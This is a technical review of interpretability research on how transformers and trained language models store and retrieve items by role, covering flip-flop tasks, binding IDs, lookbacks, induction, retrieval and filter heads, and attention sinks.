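A model could answer all 10,000 questions in the Brown group's main test set correctly, and still have a true error rate of up to about 0.03%. The test set also uses only short sequences. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) had already shown why small error rates and longer sequences matter in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*.

Their task resembles reference-back with one register and two symbols. Each instruction is write, read or ignore, followed by a 0 or a 1. After a read, the model has to output the bit that came with the latest write. The training sequences had 512 tokens, and about 80% of the instructions were ignore, so the latest write was typically around ten instructions back. In the "sparse" test sequences, 98% were ignore, and the gap grew to around 100. In the "dense" test sequences, only 10% were ignore, so writes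 were close together.

Transformers learned the training distribution almost perfectly but made scattered errors on both tests. The number of errors varied widely between seeds, and even between points in the same training run. A one-layer LSTM trained on a twentieth of the data made no errors in any of 100 runs. Liu and colleagues trained 10,625 transformers to find a fix. Larger models and more training helped somewhat, and some changes to the training method cut errors by a factor of ten or more, but none removed them reliably. Training on the rare kinds of sequence worked best by far, with no detected errors in 6 of 25 runs.

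Part of the problem is that softmax attention spreads out as sequences grow. Suppose the score for the right item exceeds each of $n$ other scores by 5. Its weight is

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1 + n e^{-5}}$$

This is 94% with nine other positions, but only 23% with 500. Training models to attend more sharply reduced errors, but the models then sometimes put nearly all their attention on the wrong write.

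Recency can also make a gate fail on longer sequences. The scoring rule constructed in the previous section works for ten trials, but in a longer sequence, a symbol stored in trial 1 scores 42, while an ignored symbol for the same register in trial 12 scores 44, so the gate fails. *TRA* (2025), which proposes a modified form of attention, attributes failures on longer sequences to this kind of conflict between content and position. Soni and colleagues say they have yet to study sequence length, so the perfect scores in their experiments may not hold for longer sequences.

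Later designs have reduced the errors by changing attention itself. In a standard transformer, an old key never changes. *PaTH Attention* (2025) lets every token in between alter how well a query matches an earlier key:

$$s_{ij} = k_j^\top \left(\prod_{t=j+1}^{i} H_t\right) q_i, \qquad H_t = I - \beta_t w_t w_t^\top$$

The model computes the direction $w_t$ and the strength $\beta_t$ from the token at position $t$. If $w_t$ has length 1 and $\beta_t = 1$, the matrix $H_t$ removes everything along that direction. A new write could therefore make older writes impossible to find, much as a register loses its old contents. With one layer and two heads, a model with this design made no errors on sequences like those in training and had an error rate of 0.0001% on sparse ones. The same small model with rotary position encoding, a widely used method, had error rates of 6.9% and 40.3%. This comparison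 puts the standard design at a disadvantage, because with one layer it cannot combine a write instruction with its bit before the lookup. Liu and colleagues prove that two layers are enough in principle.

Some recurrent networks fall short of the LSTM's perfect record. *The UNDO Flip-Flop* (2026) reports that Mamba 2, which carries a running state forward instead of attending to earlier tokens, reached 100% on familiar kinds of sequence and 96.25% on unfamiliar ones in the standard flip-flop task with one layer. A second layer raised accuracy on unfamiliar sequences to 99.05%.

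## How do trained language models store which item belongs to which role?

Ordinary text contains few instructions as explicit as Store and Ignore, but it contains many sentences such as "The jam is in box B, and the pen is in box C." To answer "Which box holds the jam?", a language model has to match each letter to its object, because both letters are still in the context. The object serves as the role and the letter as the item, like Reg0 and Sym5 in the reference-back-2 task. The Brown group's small models saw the same two registers in every training sequence, however, while a language model has to turn "jam" into an address as it processes the text.

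### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models store these pairings using binding IDs. The model attaches the same temporary tag to both members of a pair. When asked which box holds the jam, it looks for the box letter with the matching tag.

In this hypothesis, the tag is a vector that the model adds to the vector for the word itself. The activity at the four important words would then be

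$$z_{\text{jam}} = f(\text{jam}) + b_1, \quad z_{\text{B}} = f(\text{B}) + b'_1, \quad z_{\text{pen}} = f(\text{pen}) + b_2, \quad z_{\text{C}} = f(\text{C}) + b'_2$$

where $f$ stands for the word's content. The two halves of a tag, such as $b_1$ and $b'_1$, can be different vectors as long as the model treats them as a match.

To test this, Feng and Steinhardt gave LLaMA-30b prompts that placed two people in the capitals of two countries, such as Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and asked which city one of them lived in. They averaged the activity at the second country over many prompts and subtracted the average at the first. This largely cancelled out the countries themselves and left the difference between the tags, $b'_2 - b'_1$. Adding this difference at the first country and subtracting it at the second swaps the tags but not the countries. In the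 running example, this swap would give the letter B the pen's tag, so the model should answer that the jam is in box C.

| Intervention | Original answer, first person | Original answer, second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the people's tags | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |
| Swap both, with random vectors of the same size | 97% | 100% |

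The measure compares only the two countries in the prompt, so a model choosing between them at random would score about 50%. A score near zero means the model almost always chose the other person's country. Swapping both sets of tags restores the original pairs, as the hypothesis predicts.

The tags also work across tasks. In prompts with three pairs, where chance is 33%, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags with tags from other tasks. Accuracy was 88% with tags from the same task, 80% with tags from a task about fruit and 71% with tags from a task about coloured shapes. It was 87% with tags from prompts that listed all the people before any of the countries, so the tags don't depend on the two words being adjacent. Accuracy fell to 47% with tags from a task whose attributes were several tokens long.

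Binding IDs appeared in every sufficiently large model of the Pythia and LLaMA families, and the interventions worked better in larger models. One exception was a question-answering task, in which the model used a different mechanism called direct binding.

In a further experiment, Feng and Steinhardt swapped the position information for two people, so that the activity for each appeared to come from the other's place in the text. The model's answers hardly changed, which shows that it finds a pair by its tag rather than by its current position. The tag itself could still stand for "first pair" or "second pair", and later studies suggest that it often does.

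### Lookbacks

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), Prakash, Shapira and colleagues traced how a tag leads to an answer. They gave models short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, then asked what one character believes a container holds. Their main results come from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, with further tests on Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Each intervention used 80 examples that the model had answered correctly.

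Prakash and colleagues call the mechanism a lookback. The model makes two copies of an order number, such as "first character" or "second drink". They call this number an ordering ID, a term from earlier work by Dai and colleagues. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier word next to the payload, which is the information that may be used later. The other copy, the pointer, goes to the later position where the payload will be used. The pointer forms a query, the address forms a key, and when they match, attention brings the payload forward.

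The model needs two lookbacks to answer the question. In the running example, they would work like this:

1. **Number the words:** The model marks "jam" as the first object and "B" as the first box. It also copies the jam's number to the position of "B".
2. **Find the box's number:** At the end of the question, the jam's number serves as a pointer. It matches the address at "B", and attention retrieves the payload "first box".
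3. **Find the letter:** "First box" now serves as a pointer itself. It matches the address at "B" again, and attention retrieves the letter.

The best evidence for the intermediate step comes from copying activity between two prompts that ask about Carla's drink. In the first story, Bob pours beer and then Carla pours coffee. In the second, Carla comes first and pours tea. Prakash and colleagues copied the activity at the end of the second prompt into the first. Copying it after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea", so the activity there already encoded the drink itself. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", which neither prompt would produce by itself. The activity in those layers seems to have meant "the first drink", which was beer in the first story.

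Two more experiments resemble the key and query patches in the small model. In the first, the researchers replaced the activity at each drink with activity from a story in which the same drink appeared in the other sentence. This changed the drinks' order numbers but not the words, and the model answered with the other drink. In the second, they swapped the order information at the characters and containers but kept the activity at the drinks fixed. The pointer then led to the wrong address, and the answer changed again. When the activity at the drinks was not kept fixed, the effect did not appear, as one would expect if the pointer and the address come from the same source and change together.

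Prakash and colleagues and Feng and Steinhardt replaced the residual stream at a position, or a subspace of it, rather than a key or a query alone. These experiments support the idea that the address acts through the key, but they isolate the key's role less clearly than the patches by Traylor and colleagues did, because the model computes keys, values and queries from the residual stream.

### Three ways to find a box

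Both studies used prompts with only two or three pairs. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) used up to 20 pairs and found that an order number alone often isn't enough. It tested nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on two binding tasks, and tested two of those models on ten.

The researchers distinguish three mechanisms. The positional mechanism searches for a pair by its position in the order. The lexical mechanism searches for the pair that contains the word in the question. The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer word itself, which the model found in an earlier step.

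Normally all three lead to the same box, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues built pairs of prompts for which the three would lead to different boxes. In one prompt, the bottle is in box C, the pen in A, the ball in Q and the rock in N, and the question is about the rock. In the other, the bottle is in box Q, the ball in A, the pen in C and the rock in N, and the question is about the pen. The researchers copied the activity at the last token of the second prompt into the first, just before the layer where the model retrieves the answer.

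| Mechanism | Copied signal | Answer in the first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | "third pair" | Q |
| Lexical | "pen" | A |
| Reflexive | "box C" | C |
| No effect of the patch | none | N |

With 20 pairs, the positional answer dominated when the signal pointed to the beginning or end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many of the other answers came from nearby pairs, which suggests that the model encoded the position only roughly. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms had more influence there.

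The choice between these two mechanisms depends on word order. If the question is "Which box holds the jam?", the lexical mechanism can work because "jam" comes before "B", so the activity at "B" can contain information about the jam. If the question is "What is in box B?", the answer is "jam", which the model read before "B". The attention mask prevents the activity at "jam" from including information about the box. The model can instead copy a pointer to "jam" forward to "B". When asked about box B, the model retrieves this pointer and follows it back to "jam".

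A pointer to the answer is hard to distinguish from the answer itself. To tell them apart, Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied the model's activity from a prompt whose answer was, for example, "cod" into a prompt that did not contain that word. When they copied activity at the layer before retrieval, the model did not answer "cod", because the word the pointer referred to was missing from the second prompt. When they copied it one layer later, the model did answer "cod", so the activity at that layer contained the word itself.

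They also wrote a formula for how the three mechanisms combine. If $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the pairs to which the positional, lexical and reflexive signals point, the score of pair $i$ is

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\!\left(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\right) + w_{\text{lex}}(i_L)\,[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}(i_R)\,[i = i_R]$$

The lexical and reflexive signals each raise the score of only one pair, the one for which its bracket equals 1. The positional signal is a bell curve $\mathcal{N}$ around $i_P$, and its width $\sigma$ depends on the place in the list. To use two invented widths, a neighbouring pair gets about 14% of the correct pair's boost if $\sigma = 0.5$ and 88% if $\sigma = 2$. With the wider curve, the model could easily choose the neighbour unless another signal favours the correct pair.

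Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted the formula's weights to how a small model, Gemma-2-2b-it, responded after interventions. The prompts described musicians, each with a genre and an instrument. The next table compares the formula's predictions with the model's probabilities on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). The columns show whether the answer was the first, second or third word of its group.

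| Prediction | First word | Second word | Third word |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the positional one | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without the lexical one | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive one | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| An exact position and nothing else | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Predicting from an exact position does worse than using no information because the predictions are confident but often wrong. The values around 0.95 are for probabilities averaged over 150 interventions, so they do not mean the formula predicts 95% of individual answers.

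The results changed little when the researchers varied the wording or put neutral filler sentences between the pairs. With very long fillers, up to about 10,000 tokens in total, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional signal became less precise, especially for the earlier pairs.

An order number is an address that a language model can use for any object, much like a stripe in the PBWM model or one of the pointers that Kriete and colleagues added to it. But the small model's lookup is closer to the lexical mechanism, because its keys encode the register named in the trial and its queries match that name. The order-number and lexical mechanisms both find an item through its partner rather than its own content. The reflexive mechanism does not fit the definition of role-addressable memory, because it ends with a search for the answer word itself.

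### Order and identity inside the keys

If the keys are the addresses, they should contain the order number and the object's identity. Lee and colleagues found both in the keys of Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct, using the contrastive method described earlier. Their prompts had nine objects in nine boxes. In Llama, they selected nine heads that attended to the correct box at least 30% of the time.

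To isolate order, they took the box whose place in the list matched that of the object in the question and compared its key with the other boxes' keys. They shuffled the order of the objects but always asked about the same one, so its identity could not explain the difference. To isolate identity, they changed which object the question asked about, such as from the jam to the pen, and compared the keys of the two boxes. Order usually took up two or three dimensions of a head's key and query space, and identity nine or ten.

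They then edited the keys. For the correct box and a random other box, they exchanged only the part of the key that lay in one of these subspaces:

$$\tilde{k}_{\text{B}} = k_{\text{B}} + P\,(k_{\text{C}} - k_{\text{B}}), \qquad \tilde{k}_{\text{C}} = k_{\text{C}} + P\,(k_{\text{B}} - k_{\text{C}})$$

The matrix $P$ keeps the part of a vector inside the subspace and removes the rest. Swapping order or identity alone moved some of the attention from the correct box to the other one, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping within random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect. The order directions also worked for objects that the researchers had not asked about when calculating those directions.

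An attention score is a sum over dimensions, so it's possible to split it into contributions:

$$s_j = s_j^{\text{order}} + s_j^{\text{identity}} + s_j^{\text{rest}}$$

This resembles the scoring rule built earlier for the small model, which gave a trial points for each matching property. In an example from one head, identity contributed more than order, though this may be partly because identity has more dimensions. Both also gave some weight to wrong boxes. The remainder was substantial, so the head also used information that neither feature captures.

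Of the binding studies discussed here, this one gives the most direct evidence that keys act as addresses in a language model, because the researchers changed only the keys. However, they measured attention, not whether the model named a different box, and other heads could compensate for the change, as in the experiments on backup heads. Qin and colleagues showed that editing key-value pairs can change a language model's answers, but they changed more than the addresses.

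### Heads that work with roles

None of these experiments shows whether different heads do different memory jobs. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) make the clearest case that they do, in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They tested Llama3-70B on the ABA and ABB patterns that Li and Webb later used to train small models. Each prompt contained two complete examples and a third missing its last item. For instance, after "cup dog cup", "sun map sun" and "hat pen", the answer is "hat". The actual prompts used random tokens instead of words, and the model completed 95% of them correctly.

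Yang and colleagues propose that three types of attention head solve the task in sequence.

| Type of head | Layers | Where it attends | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction head | early | from the third word of a complete example to the same word earlier in that example | the role of the third word, A or B |
| Symbolic induction head | middle | from the end of the prompt to the third word of each complete example | the role that the next word should have |
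| Retrieval head | late | from the end of the prompt to a word in the incomplete example | the word that fills this role |

A symbol abstraction head can ignore what a word means because of the separation between keys and values. Its keys and queries compare words, so the second "cup" attends to the first. Its values, according to the hypothesis, contain only a word's place within the example. The output at the second "cup" is therefore something like "same as the first word", which is also what the second "sun" receives. A retrieval head does the reverse. Its keys and queries represent roles, and its values contain the words. (Other researchers use the name "retrieval head" for heads that copy from long contexts.)

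To find heads that represent roles, Yang and colleagues paired each prompt with one that had the same third words but followed the other rule. The partner of the example above would be "dog cup cup", "map sun sun" and "pen hat". The correct answer to both prompts is "hat". If a head represents the role, copying its activity from the second prompt into the first should make the model apply the ABB rule to "hat pen" and favour "pen", even though that is not the correct answer to either prompt. They measured how far copying each head's activity moved the logits toward this answer.

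For heads that represent the word, they kept the rule the same and swapped only the last two words, so that "hat pen" became "pen hat". A patch should then bring the new answer with it. The two tests picked out different heads in different layers:

- Patches of roles had an effect in early layers, mostly at the third word of each complete example, and in middle layers at the end of the prompt.
- Patches of words had an effect in later layers, at the end of the prompt.

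Only a few heads had a strong effect in each test. The ten strongest heads of each type mostly attended to the positions that the hypothesis predicts, especially in the second example. The first two types produced similar outputs for the same role, regardless of the word, while the retrieval heads produced similar outputs for the same word. The researchers also ablated the heads and concluded that the three types are necessary and sufficient for the task.

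Patching heads individually makes this better evidence of a division of labour between heads than the Brown group's experiments, which always changed both heads of a layer. But the division does not match input and output gating. Symbolic induction heads choose a role and retrieval heads fetch the word that fills it, so both are part of readout. Symbol abstraction heads assign roles, which is part of what an input gate does, but they mainly do so at the third word of each complete example. The word the model reads out comes from the incomplete example. It has no earlier match in that example, so its role probably comes from its position there. The experiment therefore doesn't follow a single item from storage under a role to retrieval by that role.

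The division may also depend on the model, since Li and Webb's transformers learned symbol abstraction heads but not the other two types.

### Has anyone tested selective storage?

None of these five studies of language models tests selective storage. They test binding and lookup, as the comparison with the small model shows.

| Study | Does the model store items by role? | Is the key the address? | Is there a learned Store or Ignore decision? |
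|---|---|---|---|
| Traylor and colleagues (small model) | Yes, by register | Yes, patching only keys changed the answers | Yes |
| Feng and Steinhardt | Yes, by a temporary tag | Not tested separately from the values | Not tested |
| Prakash and colleagues | Yes, by order number | Probably, but the patches changed the residual stream | Not tested directly |
| Gur-Arieh and colleagues | Partly, by order number and by the partner word | Not tested separately from the values | Not tested |
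| Lee and colleagues | Yes, by order and by the partner word | Yes, for attention | Not tested |
| Yang and colleagues | The model uses abstract roles, but their storage is unclear | Probably, in retrieval heads | Not tested |

A model could pass all of these tests by giving every item an address and never closing a gate. In the box prompts, each object is in one box and the question can be about any object, so the model has nothing to ignore. The contents of each box also stay the same throughout the prompt, whereas the small model had to use a new entry instead of an old one for the same register.

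The filler sentences in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' experiment do not fill this gap. The researchers wrote them without objects or people to track, so a model could disregard them without deciding whether to store an item. In the reference-back-2 task, by contrast, an ignored symbol looks exactly like a stored one.

The closest case is in a second part of the study by Prakash and colleagues, where a sentence says whether one character can see the other's actions. If Carla can see Bob, the model should take his drink into account when it answers a question about her beliefs. Otherwise it should answer "unknown". The sentence controls whether a piece of information counts, much as Store and Ignore do.

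The researchers changed "cannot observe" to "can observe" and copied, or patched, the resulting activity into the original run. Patching the visibility sentence worked in layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31. Between those ranges, only patching both together worked. This fits another lookback, in which a new address works only with the matching new pointer.

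This is still not an input gate in the small model's sense, because the visibility information reaches the answer through a lookup from the question and answer tokens, and Bob's drink must remain available for questions about Bob himself. The experiment doesn't show that the sentence makes the drink harder to find by changing the drink's key. The model may store the drink either way and compute at readout whether Carla's beliefs include it, which would be closer to output gating.

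A direct test would use a minimal pair of prompts with two competing entries. The first prompt could be "Remember this: the jam is in box B. Ignore this: the jam is in box C. Which box holds the jam?" The second would change "Ignore" to "Remember", with an instruction to use the latest entry that counts. Researchers could copy only the keys at the letter C from the second prompt into the first. If the model has an input gate in its keys, the answer should change from B to C. If only patching the query or the values changes the answer, the model filters in some other way.

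Language models may have little use for such a gate. Prakash and colleagues point out that a model processes a text before any question about it appears, so it helps to assign an address to anything that might matter later. In the reference-back-2 task, an Ignore instruction guarantees that the symbol will never matter again. Ordinary text rarely provides such a guarantee, so a model trained on it might learn to store nearly everything and do most of the selection at readout.

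## Which heads in trained language models choose what is read out?

To read an item from memory, an attention head uses its query and keys to choose the item, then copies it. Researchers have named many kinds of head after what the heads copy. Such a head also works as an output gate if the current task sets its query, so that a new query retrieves a different item from the same context. To match the gate in the small model, the head would also have to find the item by its role.

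### Induction heads

An induction head continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If "Dursley" followed "Mrs" earlier, the head makes "Dursley" more likely after the next "Mrs". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) defines these heads by two properties, measured on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, and it raises the logit of the token it attends to.

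This normally takes two layers. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the key at "Dursley" can reflect that "Mrs" came before it. The induction head's query contains the current "Mrs" and matches that key. Olsson and colleagues tested this explanation by letting each head mix the previous position's key into the current one:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(a)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(a))\,k_{j-1}$$

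Here $a$ is a number that the head learns. One-layer transformers normally get little better at predicting tokens as the context grows, but with this change they did improve.

In small models without feedforward steps, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of this improvement. The researchers had only correlational evidence for their large models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) adds causal evidence from three language models. Removing the induction heads reduced the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance level at predicting artificial sequences, and made a model with 3 billion parameters much worse at it. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

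An induction head can find an item by its role, but only crudely. If a text contains "Store Reg0 Sym5" and later "Ignore Reg0 Sym4", a basic induction head at the next "Reg0" would match both symbols, because both came after that register. Its keys don't distinguish Store from Ignore, and its query is just the current token. Olsson and colleagues show a similar weakness on the opening of a Harry Potter book. Once induction heads had formed, a model became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

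### Heads that steer other heads

In GPT-2 small, one group of heads controls what another group reads. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". This is the task that later researchers used to study backup heads. The circuit has 26 heads, and its main route has three steps:

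1. **Detect the repetition:** At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and signal where it was. Some induction heads send the same signal.
2. **Pass on the signal:** At the end of the sentence, four "S-inhibition" heads attend to the second "John" and collect this signal. The S stands for the subject, John.
3. **Copy the other name:** The signal enters the queries of three name-mover heads, which then attend less to "John" and copy "Mary".

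The name mover heads copy the names they attend to. Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would output if it attended fully to a name, and that name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

To find what directs the name movers, the researchers used path patching. They replaced the names in the sentence with three unrelated ones, which removed the repetition, and sent the altered output of one head at a time into only the name movers' queries. Patching any one of four heads in the middle layers greatly reduced the preference for "Mary". Patching all four together shifted the name movers' attention from "Mary" to the first "John". Soni and colleagues later patched the queries of their small model in much the same way.

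The S-inhibition heads therefore act as an output gate for the name movers. They steer attention away from the repeated name, mostly by its position, rather than identifying the person who receives the drink. Signals that pointed to a different position weakened the preference for "Mary" at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Signals from a sentence with other names in the same positions had less than 8% of the effect of patching.

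This rule picks the name that appears only once rather than identifying the recipient, so it can fail when a passage repeats both names. When the researchers added a sentence about Mary's good day just before John hands over the milk, the model preferred "John" 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original task, even though Mary was still the natural recipient. With an extra sentence about John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors.

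Wang and colleagues did not patch the name movers' keys because they thought the key of a name so early in the sentence probably held little task-specific information. Their circuit is also incomplete. By itself it reproduces 87% of the model's preference for "Mary", but removing certain sets of heads affects the circuit and the full model very differently.

Balogh (2026), in *The Anxiety of Influence*, examined heads that detect repetition in GPT-2 small. Three heads in the first two layers attended 53 to 146 times as much from a repeated word to its first occurrence as from an unrepeated word to a random earlier position. They rank first, second and fourth on a test for duplicate-token heads, but they respond to all kinds of repeated tokens, not just names.

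Two of the three rarely responded to a new token, even after 180 different earlier tokens. The third gave false alarms for 63% of new tokens after only five different ones, and for 97% after 20. Balogh compares this head to a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that checks whether an item is in a set but makes more errors as it fills up. The formula for such a filter fits the results almost perfectly, though there are only five data points and three of them are at 100%. All these heads only signal that a token has occurred before. In the name task, the choice depends on the S-inhibition heads that receive this signal.

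### Retrieval heads

A common test of long-context reading hides a sentence, the "needle", in a long unrelated text and asks about it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, used it to find heads that copy from distant text. A head gets credit for a token if, when the model generates that token, the head attends most to the same token in the needle. If $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ the set that head $h$ copies, its score is

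$$\text{retrieval score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged each head's score over about 600 tests, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens. They called a head a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1. In models from four families, about 3% to 6% of heads were retrieval heads, and 45% to 73% scored zero. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026), which aims to improve retrieval heads, still uses the same kind of score.

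Masking the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, brought every model's result on the needle test below 50 points. Masking random heads had a much smaller effect. One needle was the sentence that the best thing to do in San Francisco is eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. With some retrieval heads masked, a model might mention the sandwich but leave out the park. With all of them masked, it fluently recommended the Golden Gate Bridge instead. Masking also hurt step-by-step reasoning, in which a model has to reread the question and its own earlier steps, but barely affected direct answers from general knowledge.

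These results show that retrieval heads are necessary for reading the needle, but not that they choose what is read. The score is higher for heads that copy, and each test has only one needle, unrelated to the surrounding text. A better test of gating would include two similar needles with different roles, such as one person's favourite park and another's. Researchers could then patch only the retrieval heads' queries and check whether the model gives the other person's park.

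### Filter heads

Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, patched only queries. They gave Llama-70B a list and asked it for the item that met a criterion, such as being a fruit. At the end of the prompt, certain heads in the middle layers attended to that item.

To test these heads, the researchers asked the model for the fruit in one list and, in a second prompt, for the vehicle in a different list that also contained a fruit. They copied the heads' queries from the first prompt into the second, and in 86% of cases the model then favoured the fruit in the second list. They had to copy the queries of 79 heads together, because changing one head often had too little effect to overcome the others.

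The query seems to contain the criterion rather than the answer, since the patch still worked in 80% of cases when the first list contained no fruit. Adding the queries for "fruit" and "vehicle" together made the model select items from either category, with a success rate of 65%.

The researchers then patched the queries and swapped the keys of the fruit and an unrelated item. The model chose the unrelated item in 78% of cases, so the keys determine which item the query matches. Of the experiments on trained language models discussed so far, these come closest to the query and key patches in the Brown group's model, because they separate queries from keys and measure the model's answer.

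Filter heads select items by their properties, but a role-addressable memory has to find whatever item fills a given role. An apple is a fruit in any list, whereas Sym5 can be in Reg0 in one sequence and in Reg1 in the next. The retrieval heads that Yang and colleagues found in abstract patterns come closer to selecting by role, though they are different from Wu and colleagues' heads of the same name. To test whether filter heads can also use roles from the context, researchers could give a model a list that assigns objects to arbitrary owners and ask for one person's object.

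When the question came before the list, transferring the queries had almost no effect. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that, in this case, the model checks each item as it reads it and marks the ones that match. To test this, they replaced the activity at every item with activity from prompts that asked for something else, so that only one item was marked, and it was not the answer to either of the main prompts. When they also transferred the question's signal in early or middle layers, the model consistently chose the marked item. When the question came after the list, the mark had little influence.

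This resembles input gating more than anything in the binding studies does, because the task affects how the model encodes an item before the item is needed. But it isn't yet evidence for an input gate in the keys, because the researchers replaced the items' activity in all layers, which changed keys and values together. They also did not test whether later queries could still find the unmarked items.

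### How a head reads nothing

The softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one even when no earlier item is relevant. Many heads then put most of their attention on the first token of the text, a pattern that Xiao and colleagues named the "attention sink" in 2023. Wu and colleagues saw this pattern in retrieval heads when a model invented an answer instead of finding the needle.

A sink can do the work of a gate. Let $\alpha_{i1}$ be the weight on the first token and $\bar v_i$ the average of the other values, weighted by the attention they receive. The head's output is

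$$y_i = \alpha_{i1} v_1 + (1-\alpha_{i1})\,\bar v_i$$

If the first token's value $v_1$ is close to zero, the output is roughly $(1-\alpha_{i1})\,\bar v_i$. When 90% of the attention is on the first token, the head outputs only about a tenth of what it otherwise would.

In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) added explicit gates instead. They tried one gate for each head's output (as in the language model Step 3.5 Flash), one gate for each dimension of that output, and gates in other places. The next table shows results for a model that uses about 2.5 billion of its 15 billion parameters for each token. Lower perplexity means that the model predicts text better.

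| Place of the gate | Perplexity | Attention on the first token |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 6.026 | 46.7% |
| Head output, one gate per dimension | 5.761 | 4.8% |
| Head output, one gate per head | 5.792 | 7.3% |
| Values | 5.820 | 29.7% |
| Keys | 6.016 | not reported |
| Queries | 5.981 | not reported |

The model computes a gate on the values at the position of the stored item, so that gate cannot depend on what later positions will need, but it computes a gate on the output at the position that reads. Qiu and colleagues think gating the output works better because the gate can remove context that is irrelevant to the current query. These output gates were mostly near zero, averaging 0.116 in the version with one gate per dimension. When the researchers kept the gates above 0.5, the attention sink returned almost in full.

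The gate also helped when Qiu and colleagues extended the models to longer texts. On RULER, a long-context benchmark, models with and without the gate both scored about 80 points at 32,000 tokens. After a further extension to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 at that length, compared with 31.7 for the standard model. They suggest that the standard model's sinks adapt poorly to the change in position encoding, though they don't offer a rigorous explanation. They released the gated models from their experiments.

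Neither a sink nor a single gate on a head can select between two items that the head has already mixed. Suppose a head reads 90% Sym4 and 10% Sym3. A gate of 0.2 reduces these to 18% and 2%, but Sym4 still contributes nine times as much. Gates on separate heads could select by role if one head always read Reg0 and another always read Reg1, because the model could then close one head and open the other. Qiu and colleagues did not test whether heads divide the context this way.

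### Does a head keep the same job?

Filter heads are specialised for selecting from lists, but not for every task that involves checking one. Sen Sharma and colleagues identified the relevant heads for each of six tasks, then blocked them from reading the prompt. They used only examples that the intact model had answered correctly.

| Task | Heads blocked | Accuracy afterwards | Accuracy with random heads blocked |
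|---|---|---|---|
| Name the matching item | 79 | 22.5% | 99.6% |
| Choose the matching option | 45 | 0.4% | 100% |
| Name the first match | 81 | 13.1% | 97.3% |
| Name the last match | 145 | 9.2% | 99.4% |
| Count the matches | 64 | 89.8% | 99.2% |
| Say whether there is a match | 21 | 98.6% | 99.2% |

Heads from one selection task mostly worked in the others, but they failed at counting. Transfer also depended on the type of criterion, as heads that the researchers found using object categories transferred a person's profession in 84% of cases, a nationality in 50%, and a rhyme in only 4%.

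A head can also look selective when it has wider effects. Balogh replaced the output of the repeated-token heads with its average, which raised perplexity by 9% on sentences with repeated words and by 13% on sentences without them. This test included a fourth head that at first seemed to belong to the group. Balogh later relabelled it because, with text length held constant, it attended to earlier text as much for new tokens as for repeated ones.

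Wu and colleagues found that heads' retrieval scores in a base model and its chat or long-context versions had a correlation above 0.8, so labels assigned in one version mostly still apply in another. Between model families the correlation was below 0.1, but this is little evidence about whether the families use similar mechanisms, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary and two separately trained models could have equivalent heads under different numbers.

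Which heads retrieve also varies with language. In *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) repeated the needle test in five languages and found that 42% to 58% of a model's retrieval heads worked in all five. They used a threshold of 0.01, compared with 0.1 for Wu and colleagues, so many of these heads copied only rarely.

They also hid a needle in one language and asked for the answer in another. "Retrieval-transition heads" are those that attend to the source word while the model generates its translation. In Qwen2.5-7B, only two of the 15 strongest such heads for German were also among the 15 strongest retrieval heads. They then masked 25 heads of each type while the models solved arithmetic word problems in which the question and answer were in the same language.

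| Model | No heads masked | Random heads | Retrieval heads | Retrieval-transition heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 60.7% | 52.0% | 38.9% | 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.7% | 23.3% | 19.7% | 7.7% |

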